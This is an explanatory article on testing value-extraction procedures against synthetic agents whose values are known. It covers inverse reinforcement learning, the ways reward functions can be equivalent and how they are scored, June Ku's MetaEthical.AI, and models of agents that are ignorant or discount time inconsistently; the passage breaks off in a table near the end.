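# Testing value-extraction specifications on simulated agents with known values

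## What is tested, and how a test with known values works

A value-extraction specification is a formal procedure that takes a description of an agent and returns a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The description may be a record of the agent's behaviour or a causal model of its brain. Researchers want these procedures mainly because an AI system that acts for people needs an account of what those people want, and nobody has found a reliable way to write one by hand. Candidates include statistical methods that fit a few numbers to a person's choices, and MetaEthical.AI, a program designed to take in a model of a whole brain.

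When someone runs such a procedure on a person, there is no independent record of the person's values to compare the answer with. The answer could be compared with the person's own testimony, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that people may be unable to introspect on preferences this complex. It could also be compared with the person's choices, but these mix what people want with the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Read naively, this behaviour suggests that the student wants to lose sleep over deadlines and then miss them. The procedure also uses testimony and choices as its input,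 so comparing its answer with them mostly checks the procedure against its own input.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that when several techniques arrive at similar reward functions, those functions are more likely to be correct. This agreement is only weak evidence, because methods that share a false assumption about people will also agree.

A *synthetic agent* is an artificial agent whose values, beliefs and biases the tester chose. Testing on one removes the difficulty, because the correct answer, usually called the *ground truth*, was written down beforehand.

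### A corridor with two rewards

These tests use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to collect reward. Its standard toy example is the gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The gridworld here is a single row of five squares, with a café at the left end and a library at the right end. The agent starts on the square next to the café, three steps from the library, and can step left or right. Reaching the café gives a reward of 4 and reaching the library gives 10. After either, the agent stays where it is and collects nothing more. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9.

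This is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states (the squares), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state, a discount factor and a *reward function*, which here gives the rewards 4 and 10. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Walking left earns 4 immediately. Walking right earns 10 two steps later, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 after discounting, so the best policy goes to the library.

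The *planner* is the algorithm that turns a reward function and a model of the world into a policy. An optimal planner sends the agent right, towards the library. A myopic planner that looks only two steps ahead doesn't reach the library, so it sends the same agent, with the same rewards, left for coffee. A Boltzmann-rational planner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β makes the agent choose the better option more often, and with β at 1 it starts towards the library 98% of the time. Shah and colleagues use the same kind of setup on a larger, 14-by-14 board, with rewards on seven squares and moves that sometimes slip sideways.

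Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it and identified its central problem, which they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. An agent that walks left may be myopic, with rewards of 4 and 10, or it may be a flawless planner for whom the library is worth anything below about 4.9. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy equally good. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, draw this set for a small board of white and grey squares. Each observed choice rules out some pairs of weights for the two colours, leaving a region of pairs that still includes the all-zero reward. Observing more of the same walk would not shrink the region, and there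 is a proof that without further assumptions no amount of behaviour can separate the reward from the planner.

### The recovery test

A recovery test asks whether a procedure returns values that the tester already knows. It goes like this:

1. The tester writes in the agent's values and biases. For the corridor these are the rewards 4 and 10 and a planner with a two-step lookahead.
2. The tester generates the data. For a procedure that reads behaviour, this means running the agent and recording its moves. For one that reads brains, it means writing out the full causal model: every internal quantity, and which of them influence which.
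3. The tester hides the values.
4. The tester runs the procedure on what remains.
5. The tester scores the output against the ground truth.

How the tester hides the values depends on which of the two types of data is used. A list of moves does not contain the reward table, so the tester only has to leave the table out. A causal model of the agent must include the part that does the valuing, so the tester can only remove the labels. A variable still named "reward" would reveal what the procedure is supposed to find.

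One walk down one corridor would give a procedure very little information, so real tests vary the layout and use repeated runs. Shah and colleagues supplied 8,000 demonstrations on randomly generated boards and averaged their results over ten runs. They say they worked in simulation because it gave them a ground truth and large datasets that would be hard to collect from people.

### When two reward functions count as the same

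Scoring is hard because an answer can differ from the ground truth in most of its numbers and still be right. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, such as doubling them to 8 and 20, changes no decision, but a negative multiplier turns the best policy into the worst. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if the steps go on forever. For example, subtracting 5 from each step lowers every route's total by 50. If the walk ended on arrival, the longer route would lose more than the shorter one, and the café would have the higher total, −1 against −5.45.

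*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a less obvious transformation. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, its "potential". In the corridor, suppose the square beside the library has a potential of 5 and every other square has a potential of zero. Stepping onto that square now gives a reward of 4.5, and stepping off it subtracts 5, so the library appears to be worth 5 instead of 10 and an empty square now has a reward. The walk to the library still returns 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.1. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting square, which is the same for every route from that square.

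Put together, two reward functions R and R′ are equivalent when

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0.

Adding a constant c is the special case in which Φ equals c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies in every layout and from every starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives the converse, that any other change can make the agent act suboptimally in some environment.

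In a single fixed environment, a reward function can change in more ways without changing how it ranks policies. If an action can lead to several states, reward can be shifted from one of those states to another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions rank all policies alike in such an environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and this redistribution. Such redistribution is dangerous if the inferred reward function will be used in another environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward function can fit the training environment perfectly and be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ.

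Differences in scale, too, are harmless only for some purposes. Halving both rewards in the corridor while keeping β at 1 lowers the Boltzmann-rational agent's chance of heading for the library from 98% to 89%. Unlike perfect behaviour, noisy behaviour therefore carries information about the size of the rewards. Scale also matters when adding one agent's utilities to another's.

### Scoring the answer

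Testers usually judge an inferred reward function by what happens when someone acts on it, because the naive score, its numerical distance from the true reward function, fails badly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues observe that a reward function scaled down far enough is arbitrarily close to its own negative, even though the two rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

*Regret* is the return of the best policy under the true rewards minus the return, also under the true rewards, of the policy that is optimal under the inferred rewards. Suppose a procedure infers rewards of 4 for the café and 3 for the library. An optimal planner using those numbers goes to the café and collects a true return of 4, while the best policy would have collected 8.1, so the regret is 4.1. Brown and colleagues define a policy as ε-value aligned if its regret is at most ε from every state. Shah and colleagues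 report the same comparison as a percentage of the maximum reward, which here would be 49%. The percentage is easier to compare across boards of different sizes, but adding a constant to the true rewards changes it without changing the regret.

Both measures can give a wrong answer a good score. If the procedure returns 4 for coffee and 6 for the library, the planner goes to the library and the score is perfect. But if the corridor is two squares longer, the same values lead the planner to the wrong choice. The library is still better on the true rewards, at 6.56 against 4. On the inferred rewards it is worth only 3.94, so the planner turns back for coffee. Gleave and colleagues call the earlier perfect score a false positive. They also warn of false negatives, where the inferred reward is fine but the planner fails to optimise it, though this need not happen on a board small enough for exact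 planning.

Their remedy, a distance called EPIC, compares the reward functions directly. It rewrites each function in a standard form that removes potential shaping, then measures the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen distribution of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is zero for equivalent functions and one for exact opposites. A small distance limits the regret of optimal policies, even under changed dynamics, if the chosen moves cover the ones those policies make. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this guarantee covers only optimal policies and measures regret in the wrong way, and they propose a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. An easier precaution for a recovery test is to score the answer on layouts the procedure was not given.

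The remaining measure is accuracy in predicting behaviour: how often the inferred reward and planner together pick the action that the agent actually takes. It is tempting because it also works on people. It is a poor guide to values. Shah and colleagues tried several ways of learning a planner and a reward from the same demonstrations, then moved the walls and asked each for predictions. For an agent that planned optimally, the results included these:

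| Method | Percentage of maximum reward | Accuracy in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned jointly from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| The same, with the planner first trained to imitate an optimal agent | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Fixed planner close to the optimal one | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The order is exactly reversed. The accuracy figures are low partly because a square often has several equally good moves, and a prediction counts as wrong if the agent happened to take another. The top row is the worrying one, because a jointly learned planner and reward can be wrong in ways that offset each other. For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves just like one that minimises its negative. When the errors offset, the pair predicts well, but anyone who optimises the learned reward alone gets almost none of the true reward.

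### Parameter recovery in cognitive modelling

Psychologists who fit mathematical models to people's choices have used this kind of check for years and call it *parameter recovery*. The modeller simulates choices with known parameter values, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the fitted values with the originals. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, treat it as a crucial part of any model-based analysis. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer for social scientists, explains why with the example of a virtual learner. The experimenter set its learning rate to 0.2 and therefore knows what the fit should return, whereas a human participant's true learning rate is never known.

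A weak correlation between true and fitted values, or a consistent bias, suggests a bug in the code (fairly likely, in Wilson and Collins' experience) or an experiment too weak to estimate the parameters reliably. The check also detects parameters that trade off against each other. If the simulated values were independent but the fitted ones are correlated, different combinations of parameter values can account for the same behaviour, as can happen with a reward and a bias.

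In their worked example, a simulated gambler chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The gambler has two parameters, a learning rate and an inverse temperature that corresponds to β above. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fit recovered both fairly well when the inverse temperature was between 1 and 10, and less well outside that range. Such partial success is common. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) recovers learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 accurately when the simulated agent's choices are not too noisy. Above 0.5, the estimates hardly respond to the true learning rate and mostly track the noise, so someone who skipped the simulation would have mistaken them for facts about learning.

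*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) comes closest in this literature to testing value extraction, since the parameters it recovers belong to a utility function. It had 73 synthetic choosers each play 60 rounds of a game about dividing money between themselves and another person. The best-fitting model had seven parameters, and the overall correlation between their true and recovered values was 0.63, though some were recovered more accurately than others. This is a mediocre result under favourable conditions, since the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the choices.

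Those conditions are the main limit of the practice. Wilson and Collins advise modellers to treat a successful recovery as the best case, because whatever produces real behaviour is probably more complicated than any model of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) acknowledges a narrower version of the problem. Its recovery analysis refits one stage of the model while holding the rest fixed, on synthetic agents that use the model's own policies, and it identifies independently generated agents as a more informative test. A tester of value-extraction specifications can build such agents with biases that the procedure does not assume.

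### Present values, corrected values and values after reflection

The tester first has to decide which meaning of "what the agent values" to test. The phrase can mean at least three things, and they need different ground truths.

*Present values* are what the agent prefers at the moment of observation, including any inconsistencies. For example, the corridor agent might discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), with k = 2. When the agent is beside the café, coffee now is worth 4 to it and the library, two steps later, is worth 2. If both rewards are ten steps further in the future, the agent prefers the library, which is worth 0.40 compared with 0.19 for the coffee. A test of present values has to accept each preference as correct at the moment the agent has it.

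*Values corrected for bias* are what remains after removing the planner's faults. Here the correct answer is 4 and 10 at all times, and the pull of the nearby café counts as an error. Shah and colleagues score their methods this way. They put hyperbolic discounting in the planner and ask the methods to recover only the reward. The tester decides where to put the discounting, and another tester could reasonably count impatience among this agent's values. The two testers would mark the same output differently, so a recovery test cannot establish which of them is right.

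*Values after reflection* are those the agent would hold once it had learned the relevant facts, noticed where its preferences conflict, and applied its own standards for what to value. Suppose the corridor agent picked up its taste for coffee from advertising and has a standing rule to discard any taste acquired that way. Its value for the café after reflection is then zero. A procedure that returns 4 and 10 has recovered the bias-corrected values exactly, but not the values after reflection.

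Establishing a ground truth for reflection therefore takes more work. The tester must specify the agent's rules for revising its values, which MetaEthical.AI represents as higher-order utility functions, and then run the revision to its end to find the right answer. If the end point depends on the order in which the agent applies its rules, the tester must also fix the order or accept a set of answers as correct.

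## MetaEthical.AI, a value specification written as a program

MetaEthical.AI is a value-extraction specification that aims to find the values a person would hold after reflection. June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, introduced it in 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* and published the specification as a computer program with commentary. She wants its output to serve as the goal of an AI system more intelligent than people. The name comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The program defines how to find human values in a brain. Ku did not try to list the values herself because she thinks they are so complex that a list could easily leave out something important.

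Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. She had long programming experience but little experience writing mathematics, and setlX let her write set theory with a compiler to catch mistakes. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. She summarized it as "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. One commenter thought MetaEthical.AI, like AIXI, was unworkable in practice but might still serve as a model of the ideal.

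Later in 2019, with *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku released an outline in English. The specification runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a causal model of the world and one of each adult brain in it.
2. Find the decision algorithm that each brain implements, meaning the beliefs, preferences and decisions that best account for its physical workings.
3. Work out what those beliefs and preferences refer to.
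4. Simulate the ways in which each person might revise their values, and combine the results into one *rational utility function* per person.
5. Combine everyone's rational utility functions into a single goal.

The machinery that MetaEthical.AI describes belongs to the people whose values it extracts, not to the AI that maximises the resulting goal. Its main function takes only the world model and the brain models as inputs, so every AI that started from the same models would get the same goal. This answers a commenter on *formal alignment*, a post about goals that would be safe to maximise however capable the maximiser, who objected that MetaEthical.AI describes the machinery of the agent and that its safety therefore depends on what does the maximising.

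### Which decision algorithm a brain implements

The inputs are *causal Markov models*. A causal model, a notion Ku takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables and functions that give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. It can be used to calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a different value. The Markov version is a convenient way to generate a causal model from a rule for moving from each state to the next. Ku imagined that an oracle would supply the models, but thought whole brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular people's brains, would probably work too.

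These models contain physical states and transitions but no beliefs or desires. A *decision algorithm* describes the same brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and decisions. Its first-order utility function concerns what to do, and its higher-order utility functions contain the agent's criteria for what to value or how to decide.

An *implementation function* connects the two descriptions by translating each brain state into a state of the decision algorithm. Ku requires that running the brain and then translating the result always gives the same decision as translating the starting brain state and then running the decision algorithm. She draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation.

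Suppose the corridor agent, with the café on its left and the library on its right, has a brain of three cells. The first cell is on when the agent smells coffee nearby, and the second is on when it is in the mood for coffee. If both are on, the third switches on a moment later and makes the agent step left. Otherwise the agent steps right. One candidate function translates the first cell as a belief that the café is next door, the second as a preference for coffee over books, and the third as a decision to step left. When the first two cells are on, running the brain first switches on the third, which translates as a decision to step left. Translating first gives an agent that believes the café is next door and prefers coffee, and the decision algorithm sends that agent left too. The two routes also agree for the other three combinations of the first two cells. If the function had translated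 the second cell as a preference for books, the routes would have disagreed and the candidate would have failed.

Many candidates pass this condition, including some absurd ones. Ku therefore ranks them by four further criteria. Each of them counts against a different kind of bad candidate:

| Criterion | Example of a candidate that does badly on it |
|---|---|
| Compression of the brain's causal transition function | A long table that lists the response to every possible state |
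| Probabilistic coherence | An agent that is 80% sure the café is next door and 80% sure it isn't |
| Instrumental rationality | An agent with every preference reversed that always picks what it likes least |
| Ambition | An algorithm that translates every brain state into the same blank state |

Compression favours short explanations. Ku measures it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Coherence also covers the agent's causal beliefs. If an agent believes that a locked door would keep it out of the library, it should also believe that it is unlikely to get in when the door is locked. Instrumental rationality applies to both levels of utility function. Ambition favours algorithms that explain as much of the brain as possible, so that the program doesn't choose a simple algorithm that explains almost none of it.

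Ku calls part of this "charity", the philosophers' term for interpreting someone so that their beliefs and choices make as much sense as possible. She needs it because the reversed agent steps left and right in exactly the same situations as the ordinary agent and satisfies the two-route condition just as well. Complete knowledge of the brain therefore does not remove the ambiguity between maximising a reward and minimising its negative. Ku removes it by adding a preference for rational explanations, an assumption that the causal model does not contain.

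This assumption can also hide a bias, as with the agent that discounts hyperbolically and turns aside for coffee whenever the café is close. One candidate algorithm models the agent as wanting the library more but weighing delays badly. Another models it as wanting coffee more whenever coffee is near, which involves no failure of rationality. The second might be longer, so the result depends on how much weight compression gets relative to rationality. If the second is chosen, this stage classifies the bias as a preference, and only the later stage of simulated reflection can remove it.

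### What the beliefs and preferences refer to

The three-cell example assumed what each cell meant, but the program has to work this out. A decision algorithm shows how a preference combines with beliefs to produce a decision. To determine what the preference is for, Ku starts with sense data, such as the smell of coffee. Each sense datum refers to its own occurrence, and all other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. The agent's concept of the café might be "whatever causes this smell and that taste".

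On Ku's account, an agent's concepts refer to the outside world in this way because of how the agent reasons. The program attributes a concept of the smell's cause only if that explains the brain's workings and behaviour better than attributing a concept of the smell alone. An agent that still walks to the café when a cold has blocked its nose is easier to explain if it has a concept of the place, while one that loses all interest as soon as the smell disappears may only have a concept of the smell.

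The main rival is the causal theory of reference, on which a mental state refers to something in the world because it is causally connected to that thing. Ku argues that meaning must involve more than the thing referred to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well pick out the same animals, yet they mean different things. She identifies meaning with a rule that gives the referent in each possible world. The rule can be fully present in the brain, so we can use it to explain behaviour without appealing to distant objects.

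The reward a tester specifies for a synthetic agent may not be the correct ground truth for testing this stage. Suppose the tester specifies a reward of 4 for reaching the café square but gives the agent a brain that represents only smells. If the program outputs that the agent values the smell of coffee, that output may be correct, in which case the tester's ground truth is wrong.

### Values after simulated reflection

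Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal higher-order decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. Higher-order decisions are about what to value or how to decide, and they are optimal when they maximise higher-order utility.

Ku first tried to extract the higher-order criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but gave this up because she came to think the brain was too messy. The final version simulates all possible continuations of the agent, each ending with a utility function, and merges these functions using three weights. *Optimality* is higher for continuations that better satisfy the agent's higher-order criteria. *Agential identity*, which Ku compares to personal identity, is higher when the continuation's values have changed less for unrelated reasons. *Likelihood* is the probability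 of the continuation.

The corridor agent acquired its taste for coffee from advertising and has a rule to discard such tastes. In one continuation, it learns where the taste came from, applies the rule and stops valuing coffee. In a second, it never finds out and goes on liking coffee, which satisfies its own standards less well. In a third, a blow to the head leaves it craving coffee above everything else. The third continuation has little influence because it gets a low weight for agential identity. Suppose the agent is four times as likely never to find out as to learn the taste's origin, and the first two continuations preserve its identity equally well. If the program multiplies the weights, the first continuation counts for more than the second only if its optimality is more than four times as high.

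Because the tester wrote this agent's rule, an answer that still includes coffee as a value would indicate a fault in the weighting or an earlier stage.

### Telling distortion from value

The longest exchange in the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* was about the word "distortion". A commenter asked how the program could measure distortion, and how it could separate distortions from values when one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in value that does not come from satisfying the agent's higher-order criteria. She expected noise, biases and mere associations to count, but this is a prediction about what the definition will cover, not part of the specification.

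This answer is useful because it replaces a judgement about which values are good with a causal question. Once the program has identified the higher-order criteria, it can check whether a given change came about through them. A tester could check this with two copies of the corridor agent that both lose their taste for coffee, one by applying its rule and the other through a random fault. The program should give full weight to the first change and little to the second.

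The commenter then asked whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku said no, even if the agent ends up rejecting it. Such a criterion is more like a reason that other reasons outweigh. The agent can judge it only by another higher-order criterion, or by the same one if it applies to itself, so there is no standard outside the agent. If someone's upbringing left them with a rule never to reconsider their moral views, the program will give that rule weight unless another of their criteria conflicts with it. Ku argues elsewhere that biases from status games are no problem for her theory, since it follows only the paths of correct reasoning. That argument works when the status game has affected what the person wants, but less well when it has shaped the criteria that define correct reasoning for that person.

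The same commenter worried that removing distortions would remove what makes people individuals and leave everyone with one perfect norm. Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects people to share many criteria because of their common evolutionary history, with subtle differences caused by their development and environment. Even a norm that everyone shared could give different results for different people if it took each person's current state into account.

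Ku also declined to say what utility consists of, such as happiness or money. Her official position is that the program identifies a person's higher-order criteria, whatever they are. Unofficially, she suspects that these criteria amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

### Merging people and ranking gambles

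Each person's rational utility function is expressed in terms of that person's own mental representations, so the program cannot compare two people's functions directly. It first replaces the representations with the things in the world that they refer to. A *social welfare function*, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one, then produces the final goal. Ku compares this to choosing a centre of gravity among the utility functions. She also uses a social welfare function in the previous stage to merge the continuations of a single person, so a fault in it would affect the result twice.

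In the 2019 version, the social welfare function ranked outcomes without assigning them numerical values. A commenter asked how the AI should then choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. An AI whose actions have uncertain results constantly faces choices like this, and a ranking alone can't settle them. Suppose the library is worth 10, coffee 4 and an empty square 0. Ignoring delay, the gamble between the library and the empty square is worth 5, so it is better than coffee. If coffee were worth 6, the ranking would be the same but coffee would be better than the gamble.

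Ku called this a nice catch and said she would probably have to make the utility functions rank lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes, instead of outcomes alone. This would solve the problem for a single agent, because preferences among lotteries that meet standard consistency conditions determine a utility for every outcome, up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. A recovery test needs this change because a planner can still choose the wrong actions when its rewards are in the right order, as happened in the longer corridor.

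The same commenter pointed out that the compromise between people changes with the ontology, the list of outcomes that the world model distinguishes. If the model merges two outcomes that everyone agrees are the same, the distances between people's rankings change. A common measure of this distance is the number of pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. Someone who ranks coffee above the library and someone who ranks it below disagree about one pair. If the model separates espresso from filter coffee, they disagree about two, although neither has changed their mind. Ku replied that this first version assumes a given ontology, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own world model. A tester would also have to supply one, and should try several.

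### The contrast with Christiano's proposal

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed indirect normativity, another formal way to define an AI's goal. It defines the goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after deliberating with vast amounts of time and computing power. Its main attraction is that it needs no theory of what beliefs and values are or where in the brain to find them. Ku's program relies on such a theory, and will extract the wrong values if the theory is wrong.

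Ku replied that biases are much more of a problem for Christiano's approach, because simulating an entire person copies all their biases along with their moral reasoning. The simulated people might become wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go mad in such strange circumstances, or gradually turn into different people. She would rather identify the process of moral reasoning and extrapolate only that. She was also unwilling to trust any individual's morality with so much at stake, since even the most virtuous people of the past had what now look like glaring moral flaws.

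The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because Ku's final specification also simulates whole continuations of a person. She adopted that method because she found the brain too messy for extracting the criteria directly. The weighting distinguishes her proposal, and is supposed to discount continuations in which the person goes mad or becomes someone else. If the weighting works, it answers the problems she raises for Christiano, but otherwise her theory has the same problems and is more complicated.

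Ku suggested checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program, in case her theory is wrong. She would ideally like the program to contain a theory that corrects itself if it starts out good enough. She would add other checks, such as making the AI show its work and evaluating its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems. She did not mention trying the program on an agent with known values.

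### What Ku tested

One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, and later pointed to the step that maps each brain to its rational self's values. Ku replied that Kolmogorov complexity was the only uncomputable part she knew of. She said that a finite approximation could replace it and that the rest was computable in principle, though the running time would be astronomical. The approximation could change which decision algorithm the program chooses. Ordinary compression software gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. If it finds the pattern in one candidate but misses the pattern in a better one, the program will choose the wrong candidate.

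In the same reply, Ku said that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were generally the easier functions, with simple test cases. The tests uncovered bugs, most of them so minor that a sympathetic programmer could have worked out what the code was supposed to do. She expected the untested parts to contain many more bugs, also fairly minor. She explained that code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing machines. The reply probably dates from before 24 November 2019, because it falls between the first post and the Berkeley announcement in the list of Ku's contributions, and a comment from that day already links to the announcement.

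These automated tests are *unit tests*, which run one function on a small input and compare its output with what the programmer expects. The function `implemented_by`, for example, finds a brain's decision algorithm. A unit test could give it three candidates with known scores and check that it returns the highest-scoring one. A recovery test would check whether the highest-scoring candidate is the algorithm that the tester built into the agent. If the scoring favours reading biases as preferences, the function can pass the unit test and fail the recovery test. Even if every procedure had a unit test and passed it, this would show only that the program does what Ku intended, not that what she intended finds an agent's values.

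Ku thought that a testing framework with stubs and mocks would help considerably. These replace a slow function with a fixed answer so that the programmer can test the functions that depend on it. For instance, a programmer could replace the search over decision algorithms and test the simulated reflection on an ordinary computer. But the replacement would supply the agent's beliefs and preferences, which are the hardest things for the program to find. A recovery test of the whole specification has to actually run that search, on an agent small enough to make it feasible.

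There is no sign that anyone has done this. As of July 2026, Ku's posts and comments on LessWrong, a forum where much AI alignment discussion takes place, contained no later test figures and no report of running the whole program on a synthetic agent of any size. She later joined a team that worked on the related problem of finding a model's concepts from how they relate to each other. Hänni, who wrote up the team's framework in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, says that it suggests many concrete experiments, but that the only ones the team had run predated the framework.

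## Agents with false beliefs and inconsistent discounting

Ku's program is far too large to run, but researchers have built and run much smaller procedures that work from an agent's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes one that uses the path an agent walks through a small town of restaurants to infer together what the agent likes, what it believes and how it discounts the future.

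The motivating example is a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats mistakes as random noise. Random mistakes would be unlikely to make him smoke every day, so a procedure that assumes them will conclude that he prefers smoking. It could assume a very high level of noise instead, but then it would predict that he behaves erratically in everything else too. In the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that people can make serious mistakes in one area without acting at random in others. A false belief doesn't explain the smoking either, if he knows the health risks and has tried to quit before. The remedy was to include specific kinds of mistakes in the model of the agent.

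### How the simulated agent chooses

The agent picks its actions by the Boltzmann rule from the corridor, also known as softmax. The probability of taking action a in state s is

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s)),

where EU is the expected utility of the action and α does the job of β. An unbiased agent adds the utility of the action itself to what it expects from its later actions:

EU(a; s) = U(s, a) + E[EU(a′; s′)].

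Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E averages over both. To make the agent time-inconsistent, Evans and colleagues add a delay d, the number of steps until the action takes place, and discount hyperbolically:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)].

When the agent actually acts, d is zero. Setting k to zero gives back the unbiased agent.

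In code, these are two short functions that call each other. One picks an action by its expected utility, and the other computes that utility by simulating the agent's later choices. The agent therefore plans using a model of its own future choices, which can be wrong.

### A donut shop on the way to the café

Each restaurant in the town has two payoffs, one on arrival and another a step later. This lets a tester build a temptation, which is pleasant at once and costs something afterwards. Suppose that k is 1, that a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and that the vegetarian café gives −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 in total and the café 10. The agent has to pass the donut shop to reach the café, and what it prefers depends on where it is standing:

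| Position | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Donut 3 steps away, café 5 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 | −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19 |
| Beside the donut, café 2 steps away | 10/1 − 10/2 = 5 | −10/3 + 20/4 = 1.67 |

The agent sets out for the café but switches to the donut shop when it is one step away from the shop, where it values the donut at 1.67 and the café at 1.5. An agent that multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay would never switch, because both values would grow in the same proportion as it approached. It would value the café about six and a half times as much as the donut from anywhere on the route.

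### Naive and sophisticated planning

How a hyperbolic discounter plans depends on whether it foresees its change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers who have similar tastes. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the shop.

Alice is a *naive* agent and Beth is a *sophisticated* one. Their programs differ only in the delay they use when predicting their own choice at a later state s′. Alice uses the choice rule C(a′; s′, d + 1), which keeps counting the delay from the present. Beth uses C(a′; s′, 0), which resets the delay to zero, as it will be when she reaches s′.

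With the payoffs above, Alice predicts her choice at the donut shop by comparing 0.5 with 1.19, and expects to walk past. Beth compares 5 with 1.67 and knows that she would stop for a donut, so the short route is worth only 0.5 to her. If a detour reaches the café in seven steps, it is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97, so she takes it. Alice takes the short route because she thinks it is worth 1.19.

Beth's foresight doesn't make her preferences consistent. If there were no detour, she would go straight to another donut shop a little closer to her starting point, because she would end up eating a donut anyway. She would walk past a donut shop only if the café were good enough for her to correctly predict that she could resist.

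### Planning with false beliefs

The other kind of mistake is ignorance. Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability p(s) for each state the world might be in, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule when it makes an observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s).

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open. From down the street it sees a dark window, which it would see 10% of the time if the shop were open and 80% of the time if it were closed. Its confidence falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or 53%. The agent then averages expected utility over the states it considers possible, including what it might observe later. Even if it reasons correctly, it can still walk to a closed shop.

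The agent likes noodles even though its walk was pointless, so the ground truth for the test has to be its utility for eating noodles, separate from any preference for the route. *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (Evans, 2015), the doctoral thesis in which Evans developed these models, draws a similar distinction between a person's actual preferences and their informed ones.

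### From a path back to preferences

Everything that defines an agent goes into one list, θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α). These are its beliefs, its utilities, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate and its noise parameter. The procedure then applies Bayes' rule again, this time to the agent:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ).

The choice rule gives the first factor on the right, which is the probability that an agent fitting this description would have taken the observed path. The second factor is the prior, which Evans and colleagues made uniform over a bounded range for each quantity. They divided the ranges into a grid and computed the result for every combination of values.

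A cut-down version of Alice's walk shows how this works. Call the closer donut shop D1, two steps from the start, and the one on the way to the café D2. Alice ignores D1, heads for the café and stops at D2. Treat this as just two choices, keep the payoffs above, and consider three candidates, of which the two discounters have α = 5:

| Candidate | Passes up D1 | Then stops at D2 | Both | Probability afterwards |
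|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 84% | 100% | 84% | 67% |
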